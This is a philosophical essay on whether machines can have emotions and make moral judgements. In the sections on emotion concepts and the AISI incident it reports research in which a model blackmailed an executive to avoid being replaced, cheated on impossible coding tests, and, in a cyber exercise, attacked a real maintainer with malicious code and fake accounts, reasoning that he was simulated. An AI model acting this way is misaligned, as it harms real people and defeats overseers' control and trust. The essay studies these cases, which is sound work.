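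Damasio's evidence for the importance of the body includes patients who have lost consciousness completely. Damage to the brainstem, where signals from the heart, lungs and gut arrive, can permanently end consciousness. People who lose large parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, may lose language or sight but remain conscious. This fits his theory, but the brainstem might instead be needed for consciousness without producing it, just as a computer needs its power cable even though no calculations take place there. Eagleman questions the theory itself. He asks why this particular exchange of signals between body and nerves should feel like anything, and suspects that "feeling" may be another name for what Damasio set out to explain.

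### Three theories of anger

Whether a machine could be angry depends on what anger is. In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) distinguishes three aspects of an emotion, each of which some theorists consider the essential one. Each group of theorists would describe the friend's anger about a forgotten lunch differently.

| What is essential | What her anger is | What a machine would need |
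|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Her view that he let her down and could have avoided it | The ability to make that judgement |
| Body | Her perception of her tense muscles and racing heart | A body, or perhaps a representation of one |
| Felt quality | What it is like for her to be angry | Phenomenal consciousness |

Appraisal theories suit a computational account best. According to these theories, people evaluate a situation by asking, usually without noticing, whether it is new, whether it affects anything they care about, whether they can control it and who caused it. Goldenberg and Gross explain in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that this is why the same event can frighten one person and excite another. The answers to these questions are information that a program could combine. But a theorist can accept that appraisal triggers an emotion without accepting that appraisal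 is the emotion.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further and says that emotions are judgements. In her view, to be angry I must believe that someone has damaged me or something close to me, that the damage is serious, that the person did it willingly and that punishment would be right. These beliefs cover nearly the same questions as Malle and Guglielmo's flow chart for blame. A machine that could work through the flow chart would therefore have most of what Nussbaum thinks anger requires.

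This theory makes it easier to see how a machine could be angry, but it doesn't help to explain moral judgement. If being angry with the man consists partly in judging that he did wrong, anger can't be what turns an unemotional thought into a moral judgement, because the judgement is already part of the anger. The claim that moral judgement requires emotion then becomes a much weaker reason to deny that machines can make moral judgements, since anything that can make the judgement already has much of what it needs to have the emotion.

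Bodily theories of emotion, such as William James's, fit less easily with the idea that emotion is information processing. James limited his theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression. Damasio's theory elaborates on James's, but according to Vršič, Damasio also criticised James for giving too little importance to evaluation. This matters because a computer could do the evaluating. Whether it could also meet the bodily requirement depends on whether something like the as-if loop is enough.

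If feeling is essential to emotion, neither appraisals nor simulated stomachs are enough for emotion unless they also produce consciousness. The simulation argument can't show whether they do.

### Anger without the feeling

Vaidya defends the judgement theory for some emotions, including anger. He notes that people who control their anger with breathing exercises or meditation can slow their heart rate and calm the feeling while keeping in mind that somebody wronged them, and may act on that judgement later. Vaidya thinks they are still angry. If so, anger can persist without the feeling or the bodily state, so neither is essential to it.

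One objection is that the anger changes as the feeling does, so the person goes through a series of slightly different angers, each with its own bodily state. Vaidya replies that this would give us far too many emotions, with a new kind of anger for every drop in heart rate. Another objection is that someone who feels nothing and is perfectly calm isn't angry. Vaidya accepts that, on his view, such a person could be angry, and considers this a strength.

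He also expects machines to achieve general intelligence, which he takes to be a sign of access consciousness. Access consciousness means having information available for reasoning, speech and action, whether or not there is anything it is like to have it. He argues that a machine with access consciousness could make judgements, and so could make the judgement that is essential to anger.

The argument is weakest in the case of the person who has calmed down. It seems at least as natural to say that she has stopped being angry but still thinks he wronged her, as people often say of old quarrels. Vaidya's treatment of fear makes his view harder to accept. He suggests that someone who trembles on a bridge she knows is safe has only the feelings that usually go with fear, not fear itself, but most people would call her afraid.

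Vaidya also doesn't claim that machines could have every emotion, because he thinks rage, sympathy, empathy and compassion are essentially feelings. On his argument, a machine could have anger, which includes a judgement that somebody did wrong, but not compassion. Yet the studies of brain damage and alexithymia suggested that concern for others was the emotion that mattered most when people judged whether to sacrifice someone.

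### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Until recently, people arguing about machine emotion had few machines to consider. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of what happens inside one of the company's language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when an emotion is relevant to the text it is processing.

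The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote short stories in which a character felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 in all. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which at any point is a long list of numbers. To find the "desperate" vector, for example, they averaged these lists over all the stories about desperation, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. The resulting vector is a list of numbers representing the direction in which the model's activity shifts when desperation is relevant.

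The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user says they have taken the painkiller Tylenol, raising only the stated dose towards a dangerous level makes the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active.

To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, the researchers used steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activity while it runs. If the activity were the three numbers (2, 1, 4) and the vector were (1, −1, 0), steering with half the vector would change the activity to (2.5, 0.5, 4). The model then continues running with the changed activity.

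In one experiment, the model repeatedly chose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, and the researchers gave each activity a score like a chess rating. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the scores work like chess ratings, the model would go from choosing an activity over another half the time to choosing it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

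In another test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials without steering. According to Goldenberg and Gross, steering it towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction cut it to zero. The test used an early version of the model, and the released version rarely attempts blackmail.

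Other vectors had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any correct method allows. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked as the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Steering with "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and steering with "calm" made it cheat less. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning remained composed and showed no sign of the steering.

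These are functional emotions in the sense that internal states play some of the causal roles of an emotion, whether or not anything feels them. They are also some of the best evidence for the signal reply, because they affect choices in a system with no heartbeat. But blackmail and cheating are conduct, and a change in what the model does needn't mean a change in what it would judge to be wrong, as with the patients who could identify the bad decks and still chose from them.

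### Whether a model's desperation is an emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't imply that the model has any subjective experience, and that its functional emotions may work quite differently from human ones. The emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the words being processed, which may belong to the user or to a character in a story. They found no lasting activity that amounted to the assistant having its own mood, although the model can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation. They also think the same method could have found vectors for hunger or soreness, and few people would infer from such vectors that a language model gets hungry.

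In their June 2026 reply, Goldenberg and Gross reject the term "functional emotion" for what the study found. They require that a system interpret situations flexibly and that the interpretation then reorganise how the system works. When a person is frightened, for example, her attention narrows to the threat, her decisions speed up and she becomes readier to run, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross think the model's vectors only influence its output, as any other feature of the context does, because the model goes through the same fixed sequence of calculations at each step in producing text. They don't require a living body or conscious feeling, and they even accept that a frightened crowd can have a collective emotion.

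This last point proves less than they suggest. A fright changes the activity in a person's brain, but doesn't rewire it either. Language models like Claude also have a mechanism called attention, which recalculates at each step how much weight to give every earlier word. An active "desperate" vector could therefore shift what the model attends to, though this would need to be tested by experiment. The rise and fall of the vector during the programming tasks looks a little like an emotional episode, but Goldenberg and Gross are right that evidence about outputs can't establish the wider reorganisation they have in mind.

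They also object that each vector is too consistent to be an emotion, since in brain studies fear, for example, has no single signature and varies between people and occasions. They take a uniform "fear" vector to be the model's concept of fear. Some uniformity is inevitable, because averaging over 1,200 stories removes whatever is peculiar to each. Still, their reading fits the method, because the researchers found the "fear" vector using stories about characters who were afraid, and a novelist needs a concept of fear to write such stories but doesn't need to be frightened.

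In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (September 2026) accepts that language models have a limited but genuine form of functional emotion, but argues that this falls well short of emotional character, meaning a stable set of dispositions to feel and respond, such as courage. She thinks character requires an agent to have a condition of its own to regulate, a remembered past that changes how it reacts, and a sense of self that connects this past to lasting values. A model can write gratefully in one conversation, but it doesn't usually remember a kindness and go on feeling indebted for it. She also cites evidence that the values language models express become less stable as conversations get longer.

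Zare considers the objection that a written report of the machine's condition could play the same role as the condition itself. If "battery low" in a model's instructions made it conserve power, it might not matter that the warning was only text. She replies that a flat battery stops the machine regardless of the model's output, whereas a model can ignore or contradict a sentence about a flat battery. She allows that a system running on text would qualify if its reports constrained it as firmly as a flat battery does.

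Character matters a good deal to whether we should rely on someone's judgement, but it is less clear that a single judgement requires it. The men with hippocampal damage, which often leaves people unable to form lasting memories of new events, still judged whether to shoot the dying sailor. They aren't a perfect test, because their characters had formed before their injuries. But a weak and inconsistent person can also see that the man was right to stop at the accident, even if she would have driven past.

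### Emotion in the story

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (April 2026) took descriptions of people's behaviour and made two altered versions of each by adding different emotions. For example, they added "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to a narrator's description of "buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven language models rated the original and both altered versions from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

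Saim and Jiang used 4,678 disputed everyday situations and a separate set of 1,008 claims about what people deserve. The claims came in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang counted a reversal when adding an emotion made a model rate the unreasonable pair above the reasonable pair. These are the results for four of the models and for four people who rated 100 of the everyday situations.

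| Judge | Average change, positive emotion | Average change, negative emotion | Reversals, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

Positive emotions generally made the models more lenient and negative ones made them harsher, but the people showed no such pattern. Saim and Jiang conclude that models' judgements do not match humans'. This is plausible for the small models, but GPT-5.1's ratings moved no further than the people's did. Four people are also too few to establish how humans in general respond, especially since negative emotions lowered one person's average rating by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85.

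Some of the shifts may be sensible. Remorse, though a negative emotion, tended to make the models more lenient, and relief made them harsher. A narrator who feels remorse seems to recognise something to regret, and one who feels relief may have expected to get into trouble. A human judge could reasonably take either into account, just as the friend would think better of a man who was sorry he had forgotten their lunch.

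The emotion in these stories also belongs to the narrator, not to the judge, so the experiment is more like telling the friend how the man felt than making her angry. Researchers could test whether a model's own functional emotions affect its moral verdicts by steering it with "desperate" or "calm" while it judges what somebody else did.

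## Whether a moral judgement must move the one who makes it

Suppose the man had looked at the accident, agreed with a passer-by that he ought to help, and walked on to lunch with no inclination to stay. Some philosophers would say that he hadn't judged that he ought to help. If they are right, a computer that gave excellent verdicts would not be making moral judgements unless its verdicts motivated it.

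A person can be moved in this sense without feeling an emotion. A tired nurse may get up for the fourth time in a night because she thinks she should, while feeling little about the patient.

### Between belief and desire

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man shopping with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down everything he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong, whereas the man's own list is fine and he has bought the wrong thing. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should match the world. Desires are like the shopping list because people try to make the world match them. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. They usually say beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit and desires a world-to-mind one, although Sparks uses the labels the other way round.

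Moral judgements seem to fit in both directions, since they should match the facts and our actions should match them. When the man wonders whether he ought to stay, he is trying to get the answer right, and he would change his mind if he heard an ambulance coming. But once he concludes that he ought to stay, he will normally be inclined to do so. If he leaves anyway, the fault is in his action rather than his judgement.

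This is puzzling if the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is correct. According to that theory, every action requires both a belief and a desire, and nothing can be both. Three claims that each look plausible then conflict:

1. A moral judgement is a belief.
2. Whoever makes a moral judgement is necessarily moved by it to some degree.
3. A belief moves people only if they also have a suitable desire, which they might lack.

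The second claim, motivational internalism, allows for weakness of will. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), someone thinks she ought to drive a friend to the airport but lies about having other plans. Internalists accept that she can stay at home and still sincerely think she ought to go, as long as she has some inclination to go.

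Externalists think she could. They hold that moral judgements move people only if they have some relevant desire, such as a desire to do what is right (Finlay 2012, *Metaethics*). Most people have such a desire, which would explain why moral judgements usually motivate. Other philosophers keep internalism and give up the Humean theory. Some think that certain beliefs can motivate by themselves, and others think that a moral judgement is a third kind of attitude, with features of both belief and desire.

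Expressivists reject the first claim. They think that to call an act wrong is to express an attitude against it, not to report a fact about it. On this view, motivation is part of the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* notes that internalism has been one of the main arguments for such views. If moral judgements must motivate and beliefs needn't, moral judgements can't be beliefs. The attitude doesn't have to be a feeling. Allan Gibbard, for example, compares judging what one ought to do with making a plan, and a plan seems easier to build into a computer than a feeling of guilt.

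The best-known difficulty for expressivism is that people can use moral words without expressing any attitude. The friend might say, "If it was wrong of him to miss lunch, he should apologise." She isn't condemning him, but if she later decides it was wrong, she can infer that he should apologise. The inference works only if "wrong" means the same thing both times. Expressivists have replied that attitudes can conflict much as beliefs can, but philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough to explain the inference.

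Internalism is also most plausible for judgements about what one should do oneself. Faraci and McPherson, in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, set aside judgements about other people's behaviour. When the friend decides that the man did right, the accident is over and there is nothing for her to do. An internalist could say that she must still be disposed to stop if she comes upon an accident herself. But a disposition that may never be triggered is a minimal kind of motivation and is hard to test for. A computer that only reviewed other people's past conduct might satisfy this version of internalism without ever acting on a judgement.

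### Patients who are not moved

Philosophers used to argue about internalism mainly by asking whether they could imagine someone who makes moral judgements and doesn't care. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that such people exist. She thinks internalism is uninteresting if it claims only that moral judgements usually motivate normal people, since hardly anyone would disagree. If it claims that they necessarily motivate, she says there are "walking counterexamples" among people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC).

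These patients do well on tests of moral reasoning and mostly give ordinary moral verdicts, yet they often behave badly and show little emotional response. Roskies concludes that they make moral judgements without being inclined to act on them.

Her explanation is that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. Damage in adulthood cuts the route by which moral thoughts normally activate emotion and motivation, but leaves the thoughts intact. In most people a moral judgement does motivate, because of how the brain is wired, but damage can break that connection, so it isn't a necessary one.

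The evidence that the patients have no motivation is weak. A person who doesn't sweat at a picture of a mutilated body may still have some inclination to keep his promises. The patients who worked less hard than other people to earn rewards for someone else still worked. Internalism requires only some motivation, so a patient with very little motivation doesn't refute it.

### Whether the patients believe what they say

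Michael Cholbi accepts that the patients aren't moved and that they reason well, but doubts that they have the moral beliefs they express. Someone can reason skilfully from premises she doesn't hold, as an atheist can work out what follows from a religious doctrine. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) replies that this can't explain why the patients give the usual answers to moral questions. Someone who accepts only that *if* it is wrong to enslave people, it is wrong to sell them, can't conclude from that alone whether it is wrong to sell people.

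If Cholbi said that the patients merely suppose that slavery is wrong, he would have to explain how an injury turned all their moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content. Roskies compares the patients with people with hippocampal damage, because nobody doubts that those people believe the memories they formed before the damage.

Cholbi also argues that people show their beliefs through conduct as well as speech, and that the patients' conduct is evidence against what they say they believe. Roskies answers that if Cholbi means people who hold moral beliefs are always motivated to act on them, he is assuming internalism, the view in dispute. If he means they are usually motivated, the patients may be exceptions.

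His most original argument is that the patients are bad at working out what other people think, so we shouldn't trust what they say about their own beliefs. Roskies points out that they failed a test about social blunders, which requires judging how a remark will make someone feel, but passed the standard test of understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. People can also know their own beliefs without being able to attribute them to others. Fermat presumably knew that he believed his famous theorem, though he would have had no good reason to think that anyone else did.

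Roskies's arguments are stronger than Cholbi's, but they support the claim that the patients make moral judgements better than they support the same claim about a computer. We have reason to think that the patients had ordinary moral beliefs before they were injured, and no reason to think that the injury destroyed those beliefs. A computer has no earlier period in which it sincerely believed that slavery was wrong. If it gives the usual answer but acts as though the answer made no difference, Cholbi's doubt is much harder to dismiss.

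### Weaker judgements and partial ones

Roskies briefly lists several ways Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defended internalism. One is that the patients lack moral concepts. Another is that they use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, so that when they call something wrong they mean that other people call it wrong. Cholbi rejects both defences. But many people suspect that a language model uses moral words in this second way, since it learned the word "wrong" from text in which other people used it.

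Kennett and Fine also suggest that the patients are motivated. Leary (2017) develops a reply of this sort in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, arguing that the evidence doesn't show the patients to be entirely unmotivated. She suggests that when they are actually deciding what to do, they form weaker judgements about what they ought to do than other people would. A weaker judgement produces weaker motivation, and their desire for larger or quicker rewards outweighs it. So a patient might tell a researcher firmly that he ought to repay a loan, but hold that view only weakly when he has the money in his hand and sees something he wants to buy.

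Leary's explanation is attractive because the patients' troubles occur mostly outside the laboratory, where nobody is asking them questions. But if internalists may treat any lack of motivation as a sign of a weak judgement, nothing could count against their view. They need a way to measure the strength of a judgement that doesn't rely on what the person then does. Researchers could, for instance, interrupt patients while they are deciding and ask what they think they ought to do.

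Victor Kumar, writing about psychopaths, argues that the capacity for moral judgement comes in degrees, whereas most of these arguments assume that a person either makes moral judgements or doesn't. People who think an act is morally wrong normally think that it is serious, that it would be wrong anywhere, and that no authority could make it acceptable. Someone whose thinking has only some of these features has an impaired capacity for moral judgement. On this view, psychopaths don't refute internalism, although Kumar thinks internalism does little to explain what is wrong with them. His approach suits computers too. A machine might classify acts much as a competent judge does and still be only partly capable of moral judgement, in which case there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it can make moral judgements.

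### What would count as moving a computer

Imagine a sales program that has to decide whether to tell a customer about a fault in a kettle. Lying would bring in 10 and telling the truth 5. Another part of the program rates how wrong each option is, giving the lie 6 and the truth 0. The program then chooses whichever option has the higher value, where

value = profit − *w* × wrongness

and *w* is the weight that the engineer has given to wrongness.

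| *w* | Value of lying | Value of telling the truth | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Lies |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | Lies |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Tells the truth |

With *w* at 0, the rating has no effect on the choice. With *w* at 0.5, the program still lies, but the rating counts against lying, and the program might not have told a slightly less profitable lie. Internalists describe the woman who doesn't drive her friend to the airport in much the same way. So if "moved to some degree" means only that the verdict carries some weight in the choice, an engineer can satisfy internalism by adding one term.

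An externalist would say that *w* doesn't affect whether the rating is a moral judgement, while an internalist would say that the rating isn't one if *w* is 0. Neither has to say that raising *w* makes the rating a moral judgement, since the 6 might measure only the risk of being sued. An expressivist would look for the judgement in the program's whole pattern of choices, including whether it objects when other programs lie, rather than in the number 6. Someone who thinks moral judgements are a third kind of attitude would want a single state that both has to fit the facts and directs the choice.

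Reinforcement learning seems to offer such a state. Sparks first considers the reward function, the rule that scores an agent's actions while it learns. The agent doesn't decide what the reward is, which makes the reward a little like an objective standard, and the reward shapes everything the agent learns to do. But the finished system needn't consult the reward function. If engineers reward a language model for refusing to help with fraud, it will usually keep refusing after the rewards stop, because training has left it disposed to refuse. Similarly, a woman whose parents praised her for honesty may be honest long after they have died.

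A better candidate is the value function, the agent's own estimates of future reward. Sparks grants that these resemble both beliefs and desires. The child in the earlier example had learned to attach a value of −8.93 to pushing people. She corrects this number when events turn out differently, as she would a belief, and it steers her away from pushing, as a desire would. A defender of Hume could reply that the number is just a belief about reward, and that the desire lies in the rule of choosing the highest number. Both descriptions seem to fit the program, which suggests that the Humean theory may be more a way of dividing minds into beliefs and desires than a discovery about them.

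A system's trained disposition to behave well doesn't show that its moral verdicts move it. A model might refuse requests for help with fraud because they contain certain words, regardless of what verdict it would output about fraud. The natural test is to change the verdict and see whether the conduct changes too.

### An attack that the model called harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran something close to this test in 2026. That July, it had given Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic, the task of retrieving a piece of protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In the worst of the 43 runs, the model submitted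 malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in a simulation. On long tasks, the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on, with another program generating simulated responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

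The extra information changed the model's answers but not how often it attacked. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The most obvious interpretation is that the model, like Roskies's patients as she describes them, reached the right verdict and wasn't moved by it. One reason for caution is that "This would harm a real person and is outside the task" is close to a moral verdict but isn't one, since someone could say it while thinking the attack justified. Another is that the model did respond to some things in its summary. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs, so an instruction stopped it far more often than evidence of harm did.

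Timing also mattered, because information about harm affected the model's behaviour much more before the attack than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic replayed the original incident. When the model's notes included a warning before the attack that it might harm real people, the chance that the model would start the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

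On another interpretation, suggested by Leary's defence of internalism, the model didn't make the same judgement while working as it did when asked. In the runs where models attacked, they mentioned harm to real people in their written reasoning only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also often argued, on bad grounds, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The further it got with the task, the more often it said, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated.

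On this interpretation, the model's conduct agreed with its verdict at the time, but the verdict was convenient. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue, and that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for these explanations is indirect. People reason in a similar way, as when a man who is late for lunch persuades himself that someone else must have called an ambulance.

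The experiments can't decide between these interpretations, partly because the researchers had to rely on what the model wrote about its own reasoning. Six of the seven models they compared often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but this may be partly because it suspected a test.

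Whatever the explanation, asking a model for its verdict is a poor way to learn what will guide its conduct. An externalist can accept this and still hold that the model may have made a moral judgement. An internalist has to look at the whole record, and it is hard to classify a system as simply moved or unmoved when a warning nearly always stops it at the start but hardly ever later.

### Standing back from a goal

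Sparks requires a judge to be able to step back from its own motives and assess them, which is more than being moved. An agent that exists to maximise a fixed reward can work out how to get more of it, but it can't ask whether getting it would be good, or if it can, the answer doesn't affect what it does.

In chess this doesn't matter, because a good move is just one that makes winning more likely. But Sparks points out that the same move could be a blunder, a kindness to a child, or part of a plan to hustle an opponent. Judging the move morally means considering the player's aims, so players who judge their own moves morally have to question their own aims.

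The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave, rather than starting with a fixed goal. Sparks considers this promising but insufficient, because with enough observation such a machine might become completely certain of what people want, and people have wanted terrible things. At various times, most people in a society have preferred to keep others in servitude because of their race or sex. A moral judge who was certain of what people wanted could still ask whether it was right.

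Keeping the machine uncertain forever might not help much. Suppose it gives a 70% chance to one reward function and 30% to another, and maximises expected reward. Until it learns more, it will behave exactly like a machine with a single fixed goal that blends the two in those proportions. Sparks suggests that moral thought may need a kind of uncertainty that probabilities can't express, but doesn't say what that would be.

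It isn't clear that people have this deeper kind either. A woman who wonders whether her ambition is a good thing may test it against what she owes her family. Later she may ask whether she owes them so much, perhaps by considering what she wants from life. She can question any of her aims, but only by relying on others that she isn't questioning at the time. A computer with several goals could do that too, if its conclusions could change those goals. Many language models will already discuss at length whether their instructions are good, but after Mythos 5, one would want to see whether the discussion has any effect. Sparks sees no reason why a machine couldn't have the required distance from its own motives.

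### Not giving a damn

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a broader distinction between "reckoning", the kind of calculation at which computers excel, and "judgment". By "judgment" he meant dispassionate thought that is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suits the situation. Mitchell (2026) explains in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that "dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, not indifferent. Smith thought that a judge has to care about the world, especially about the difference between how things are and how they seem.

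In his view, computers represent the world in ways that matter to us but not to them, and "They don't give a damn." The phrase comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained in the 1970s that this was the trouble with artificial intelligence. Mitchell quotes a similar remark by Margaret Boden, that robots won't take over because "they couldn't care less". Boden's remark is less comforting than it sounds, since Mythos 5 kept pressing the maintainer to accept its code after a refusal, and nobody has shown that it needed to care about anything to do that.

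Not giving a damn could mean not caring about doing right, or not caring about getting the judgement right. A juror who thinks the defendant was wrong to steal, but has no objection to stealing himself, doesn't care about doing right. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether such a person is possible. A juror who votes for whichever verdict will get him home by six doesn't care about getting the judgement right. Smith stresses this second kind of caring. Even an externalist might hesitate to say that the second juror has judged the defendant rather than merely announced a verdict.

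This is a serious complaint about a system that decides a real person is simulated because that suits its task. But Smith's "judgment" is an ideal to which he thinks human thinking should aspire, and people often fall short of it. They condemn others out of habit, on hearsay, or because their friends do, and we still call these moral judgements, though bad ones. A computer could also fall well short of Smith's ideal and still make moral judgements of that quality.

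Smith also didn't claim that AI is limited in principle. He wrote that nothing in AI "as currently conceived" comes close to judgment, and he took seriously the idea that we will soon live with intelligent creatures of our own design. He published his book on the subject in 2019, before today's language models, but Mitchell thinks Smith's complaint still holds because a chatbot has no self for which anything is at stake.

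If giving a damn depends only on how a system treats evidence and what it will give up, a computer could learn to do it. It would check convenient conclusions at least as carefully as inconvenient ones and abandon a task when it found that the task was hurting someone. Mythos 5 mostly failed to meet that standard, but another system might meet it. Even perfect conduct wouldn't prove that a machine gave a damn, though, if doing so also requires that things matter to the machine from its own point of view.

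## Whether understanding wrongness takes consciousness or a human life

If the man simply forgot about lunch, his friend can say he was wrong because he hurt her, and she knows what being hurt is like. A computer can produce the same sentence without ever having felt anything. Some philosophers conclude that the computer doesn't understand what it is saying, because understanding wrongness takes consciousness. Others object that the computer hasn't lived a human life. People have reason to listen to the woman about letting friends down because friends have let her down before, and she has let them down too.

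### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no phenomenal consciousness. It shivers and complains about the cold but feels nothing. Philosophers mostly use zombies to argue against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. If a being could be physically identical to us without being conscious, consciousness would have to be something beyond the physical.

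In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) considers whether a zombie, a creature that acts like a person but feels nothing, could be a moral agent. It could give to charity, betray a friend and apologise afterwards without sympathy or guilt. Véliz accepts that we can imagine such a creature, but thinks it makes no sense to call it a moral agent. She regards algorithms as partial zombies because they do some things that people do, such as choosing whom to hire, without feeling anything.

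Véliz's main argument is that anyone who is responsible for hurting people must understand what hurting them means, which she thinks takes experience of pain. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop treading on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, because someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour. But if a machine felt nothing, she says, its values would be only "items on a list", perhaps each with a number for its importance.

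Some of Véliz's other points are now out of date. In 2021 she wrote that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it, and that an algorithm that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges can't wonder whether preying on vulnerable people is wrong. A language model can now discuss that question, and may refuse to write advertisements for such colleges. Véliz could answer that the model still doesn't care, so her case now depends mainly on the claim about feeling.

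Véliz's conclusion is about moral agency, which takes more than moral judgement. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. A machine that was responsible for nothing might still judge what people did. Véliz would disagree, since she also claims that only something that can feel pleasure and pain can identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. But part of her case is a practical warning that if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to keep blaming those people, but it doesn't show whether a program can judge. A law firm may have to pay for a lawyer's bad advice even though it was the lawyer who made the judgement.

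### Acting for reasons without feeling them

Semler (2025) defends the opposite view in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that is meant to be a moral agent but that nobody can make conscious. Moral agents need to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and Semler argues that the robot could do all of this. If so, it could presumably make moral judgements too, since it would have everything they seem to require.

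On the usual theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything in particular, and neither does wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. Semler concludes that a robot could have such states without being conscious. A critic might say that a teacher wants the marker only as a means to something she would enjoy. Semler replies that even her wish to share her knowledge needn't feel like anything, and that any pleasure she gets from satisfying a desire is an effect of satisfying it, not the desire itself.

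Responding to moral reasons doesn't obviously require feeling either. Suppose a man would have to injure a bystander to take the quickest way home. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be ready to choose differently if the facts change. A robot could do all this by processing information. Véliz insists that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it feels the reason's pull. Semler answers that people often feel such a pull but can also decide without one, and sometimes have to resist it, as when self-interest makes the wrong choice attractive.

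### Red and wrong

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp the concept of wrongness without moral emotions. According to Semler, he compares wrongness with the concept of red. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light from anything she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But Rodogno thinks she couldn't grasp why some colours are calming or cheerful, because that depends on how they look. He thinks someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part of the meaning of "wrong".

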